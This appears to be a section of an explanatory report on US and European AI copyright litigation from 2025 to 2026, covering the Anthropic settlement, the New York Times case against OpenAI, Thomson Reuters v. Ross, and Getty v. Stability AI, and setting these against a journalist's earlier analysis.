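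### The showdown at the Library of Congress

Robertson opens her article by joking that copyright law had not been so exciting since "last month's showdown at the Library of Congress", without explaining the reference. The Library houses the US Copyright Office. On 8 May 2025 President Trump fired the librarian of Congress, Carla Hayden. The next day the Copyright Office published a draft report on AI training, which concluded that some training would be fair use and some would not. On 10 May the administration fired the head of the office, Shira Perlmutter, who later sued over the dismissal. Because of the timing, critics suspected that she was fired over the report.

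The Copyright Office's draft, released weeks before Chhabria ruled, also bears on the Meta case. It tentatively endorsed the idea of market dilution, according to Public Knowledge's *Courts Agree*. Chhabria also cited a 2024 article by the law professor Matthew Sag, who had discussed the idea and argued against counting such harm. The theory therefore predates the ruling, although Authors Alliance wrote that Chhabria "invents" it and no earlier court had decided a case on it.

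### Other readings of the rulings

Many commentators shared Robertson's view that the companies had won less than it seemed. Tech Policy Press' *In Copyright Wins for Anthropic and Meta, Judges Leave Ample Room* called the Anthropic ruling extremely narrow. Publishers Weekly titled its article *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge*. In *Mixed Decision in Anthropic AI Case*, the Authors Guild called the Anthropic ruling mixed, a description that differs from Robertson's "qualified" victory only in emphasis.

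Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for access to information, stressed that the judges agreed on four points: training is transformative, outputs matter, authors have no right to a market for training licences, and pirated sources do not by themselves make training unfair. It identified one main difference, over market dilution. Robertson writes mostly about that difference and piracy, but the two accounts largely describe the same holdings.

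However, Public Knowledge gets the decisions wrong on two points. Its main conclusion is that both judges held AI training to be fair use, but Chhabria expressly limited his ruling to the authors in that case and their evidence. It also says that both companies used pirated books in some ways that fair use did not protect. That was true of Anthropic, but Chhabria had found Meta's downloads fair and had not yet decided the distribution claim. Like Robertson, the group missed the judges' other major disagreement, which was over piracy.

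Authors Alliance disagreed with Chhabria about the law. It argued that the Supreme Court's rule on substitution excludes dilution, and that no court had ever let speculative market harm defeat a transformative use. It warned that if dilution counted, people could challenge almost any new technology for crowding existing works. It also doubted that an author could trace lost sales to one company's model. The first objection is a serious one for an appeals court. The difficulty of proof is a weaker objection to the theory, since Chhabria required that proof and ruled against authors who lacked it. Robertson doesn't discuss whether Chhabria was right about the law, but she seems to share the worry behind his argument, calling AI systems "spam machines" when she summarises it.

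Robertson doubted that Chhabria's remedy would help. He expected companies that lost to pay for licences and carry on, and he called the idea that such rulings would halt AI development "ridiculous". The former Meta executive Nick Clegg had said that requiring permission would kill the industry. Robertson found this "increasingly dubious", though she thought smaller and open-source developers might be much more vulnerable. But if the companies can afford to pay, their models will keep flooding the market, and she asked whether payments to today's artists could make up for "the blighting of the next" generation. Authors Alliance also doubted that licence fees would protect future authors, and expected most of the money to go to large publishers and other content owners. It took this as a reason to reject Chhabria's theory, while Robertson asked whether copyright was the right tool for the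 problem.

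## The settlement and the questions left open, July 2025 to December 2026

Robertson's June 2025 analysis left open what pirated books would cost the companies that had used them, whether market dilution could defeat fair use, and when a chatbot's output infringes copyright. She appears to have written very little about any of these questions since. In April 2026 that analysis was still the newest AI copyright piece under her name on The Verge's copyright page. Her colleagues had covered the subject in the meantime, including Elizabeth Lopatto, who wrote about the record labels' fight with AI music companies, and Lauren Feiner, who covered a bill that would let copyright owners find out whether a developer had trained on their work.

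Robertson worked on other legal stories in 2026, including a column on Apple's antitrust fights over the App Store and posts from the trial in Elon Musk's suit against Sam Altman.

### The Anthropic settlement

In July 2025 Alsup let the three authors suing Anthropic represent the copyright owners of all the books the company had downloaded from two shadow libraries, if those owners had registered their copyrights in time. That condition, along with many duplicate files, reduced seven million downloads to 482,460 books. Anthropic agreed to settle in August, a few months before the trial on damages. In September, Hayden Field reported in The Verge that the settlement was for $1.5 billion.

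Alsup at first declined to approve the deal and sent the parties a list of questions. He gave preliminary approval on 25 September, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Preliminarily Approves $1.5B Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2025). Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín took over the case after he retired. *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court* (Pawlak, 2026) reports that she gave final approval on 20 July 2026 and overruled all 53 objections.

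US law sets statutory damages at $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the books in the settlement, the sums work out as follows:

| | Per book | For 482,460 books |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory minimum | $750 | $362 million |
| Settlement, before fees | about $3,109 | $1.5 billion |
| Maximum if not wilful | $30,000 | $14.5 billion |
| Maximum if wilful | $150,000 | $72.4 billion |

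Anthropic paid about four times the statutory minimum and 2% of the maximum. The authors' lawyers received more than $101 million, according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic’s $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026). That leaves roughly $2,900 a book before other costs, which many authors must share with a publisher. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that owners had claimed about 91% of the books by the time of final approval.

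The authors gave up the chance of a far bigger award, but they also avoided an appeal that might have left them with nothing. Anthropic could have cited Chhabria's ruling that Meta's downloads were fair use in that appeal.

The settlement sets no precedent on training. A judge approving a class settlement decides whether the deal is fair to class members, not which side was right about the law. The claims Anthropic settled were also about how it got the books, because Alsup had already ruled that the training was fair use. His ruling still stands, but Silicon Canals points out that other courts don't have to follow it. Because the parties settled, no appeals court will review it.

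News reports often blurred the difference between downloading and training. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) summarises Alsup's ruling as allowing training on legally purchased books but not on illegally obtained ones, the same mistake Robertson had made a year earlier. The authors' lawyers at Lieff Cabraser were more precise. Their page on the case, *Copyright Claimholders’ Class Action Against Anthropic*, says the settlement resolves claims that Anthropic broke the law by "unlawfully acquiring books".

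Judge Stein in New York may be the next to rule on piracy. In September 2026 the Authors Guild and its co-plaintiffs asked him to find that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed copyright by pirating books, training on them and trading the books "between them as currency". Stein may follow Alsup or Chhabria but is not bound by either.

### The New York Times case and market dilution

The Times case reached the same stage the same day, 4 September 2026, when OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of five news organisations each asked Stein for summary judgment. According to PPC Land, OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, and the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken.

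Both numbers could be right, because they measure different things. OpenAI's figure, roughly one reproduction in 830,000 chats, is good evidence that ordinary users seldom get whole passages of the Times from ChatGPT. It presumably doesn't count close summaries, though, and it has no bearing on whether OpenAI was allowed to copy the articles for training. The publishers' figure measures that copying, which doesn't by itself show that they lost readers.

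The publishers argue that they lose readers because chatbot answers substitute for their articles. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) reports that they quoted Microsoft's lead lawyer, who had said that chatbots "are actually designed to answer your question" rather than supply links. This claim is more conventional than market dilution because it concerns readers who get the news from the chatbot and never visit the newspaper's site. Its weakness is that copyright doesn't cover facts. If ChatGPT gives an election result in its own words, the newspaper may lose a reader without any infringement of its copyright.

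The publishers seem to have more evidence of market harm than the authors who sued Meta, but outsiders can't judge how good it is because traffic figures and revenue comparisons are redacted in the public filings. The publishers also lost one piece of that evidence, a key study. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* that the plaintiffs' lawyers had failed to disclose that they funded it. The court granted OpenAI's motion on the issue in October, and the plaintiffs withdrew the study.

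In a brief from about September, the US government sided with OpenAI and warned that "constraining LLM [large language model] development under a misunderstanding of fair use doctrine" would hold back science and prosperity (United States, 2026). It cited Anthropic's work on protein design and an OpenAI model that had disproved a conjecture in geometry, and said its legal arguments also applied to the book authors' cases. The Copyright Office's draft report of May 2025 had been much less favourable to AI companies.

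The scientific results show that language models are valuable, but not that the models needed newspaper articles to produce those results. Jason Kint, who runs the publishers' trade body Digital Content Next, objected to this whole line of defence. Four days after the motions, he wrote in *AI's promise does not justify using any means to build it* (Kint, 2026) that copyright law does not excuse harmful copying just because the copier has ambitious technology.

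On 30 October OpenAI published excerpts from 20 filings that supported fair use, including the government's. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that several of the briefs attack market dilution. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had criticised Chhabria's ruling and praised Alsup's in June 2025, filed a brief. So did Sag, the law professor who had argued against counting this kind of harm before Chhabria adopted the theory. Their basic objection, which is close to Alsup's, is that copyright does not protect authors against competition.

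OpenAI's selection was one-sided and included no brief supporting the publishers. The publishers responded in October by asking Stein not to rule that training on news is fair use. They argued that the technology companies want to be able to copy entire articles freely, according to Law360's *News Orgs Fight OpenAI, Microsoft's Fair Use Arguments*.

Stein had not ruled by 2 November 2026, Rijo reports. Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) suggests that a win for the Times could "wreak havoc" on the AI industry's business models. Robertson had expected less disruption, since she thought large companies would simply pay for licences. Another fair use hearing, in the music publisher Concord's suit against Anthropic, was due in October, according to Clifford Chance.

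### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first appeals court ruling on AI training came in a case about a legal search engine rather than a chatbot. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that closed in 2021, had built the search engine to compete with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the legal points in a court opinion. Ross's contractors turned thousands of headnotes into questions and matched each question with passages from opinions, which they graded from "great" to "irrelevant". They compiled the results into about 25,000 memos, which Ross used to train its system to recognise a good answer.

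In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, decided on 29 September 2026, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, held that Ross had not made fair use of 2,243 headnotes. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She noted that Ross's system was not generative AI. It could only return passages that judges had already written.

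Ross argued that its use was transformative because its customers never saw a headnote, but the court looked at what the finished product was for. Westlaw and Ross both used headnotes to help people find relevant law, so Ross's use was "minimally transformative, at best", according to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026). Ross could have written its questions from ten million opinions that anyone may copy, but it used the headnotes because that was easier. It took only about one in 12,500 of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court regarded each one as a complete work and thought Ross didn't need any of them. Only the second factor favoured Ross, and only slightly, because headnotes are mostly factual. The court didn't need a dilution theory to find market harm, because Ross had openly set out to replace Westlaw and some law firms had switched.

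Commentators disagreed about the decision. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, published Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the decision a disservice to fair use and says the court misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright doesn't protect the wording of an idea that people can express in only a few ways. Brinsa thinks it would be a mistake to read the opinion as a ruling on ChatGPT.

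AI companies still have some reason to worry about how the Third Circuit treated purpose. Alsup and Chhabria both found training highly transformative, but a judge who followed the Third Circuit would ask what the product does for its users. The Times could argue that people use both newspapers and chatbots to learn the news. OpenAI could reasonably answer that ChatGPT also writes code, drafts letters and does many other things no newspaper does, whereas Ross's product had one use. The ruling does not bind Stein or the judges in California, but lawyers expect plaintiffs to test its reach almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

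### What a model produces

The June 2025 rulings offered little guidance on output, as Robertson said. Stein gave some in October 2025, when he refused OpenAI's request to dismiss the book authors' claim that ChatGPT's answers infringe their copyrights. He compared George R. R. Martin's novel *A Game of Thrones* with ChatGPT's detailed summary of it, and also considered ChatGPT's outline for an unauthorised sequel. He decided that a reasonable jury could find such output substantially similar to Martin's work. He did not consider whether the output might be fair use.

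That decision probably helps novelists more than newspapers. A novelist invents the plot and characters, so a summary that closely follows them may use protected material even if it copies no sentences. A summary of a news story mostly repeats facts, which copyright doesn't protect.

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, asked on 29 October 2026 to file a brief supporting neither side in the Times case. It agreed that training was likely fair use. But it argued that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers likely isn't, Rijo reports. A chatbot can repeat an article it has just fetched even if it memorised nothing in training. If Stein adopted this view, OpenAI could win on training and still owe publishers money for how ChatGPT answers questions about the news.

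Plaintiffs also have to show who is responsible for an infringing output, since ChatGPT produces nothing until a user types a prompt. In 2025 Stein allowed the Times to argue that OpenAI contributed to its users' infringement, but the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Cox v. Sony* makes such claims harder to prove. Copyhype (2026) therefore predicts more attention to direct liability and to the rule on "volitional conduct", which courts use to decide whether the company or its customer made the copy. Aaron Moss, the lawyer who preferred Getty's complaint to the artists', thinks this rule may shape the next phase of the litigation. Robertson noted in a 2026 quick post that a German court had held Google liable for false statements in its AI search answers, though that was not a copyright case.

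Getty's own case has gone badly in Britain so far. It sued Stability AI in London in January 2023 and in Delaware a few weeks later. During the London trial in June 2025, Getty dropped its two main copyright claims. It lacked evidence that Stability had trained the model in the UK, and Stability had already blocked the prompts that produced the disputed pictures. Getty was left arguing that Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" of its photographs and that Stability had imported the model into the UK.

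In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument because the model does not store or reproduce the photographs. She found that Stability had infringed Getty's trade marks, but only on a very limited scale, when early versions of the model generated pictures with Getty's watermarks. In December she gave Getty permission to appeal on the copyright point. A Munich court had meanwhile reached nearly the opposite conclusion, ruling that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they could reproduce. Orrick left a similar question open in the artists' case against Stability, and neither European decision binds him.

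Getty abandoned the Delaware suit in August 2025, after a long dispute over jurisdiction, and sued again in San Francisco, where it can still pursue the training claim it dropped in London.
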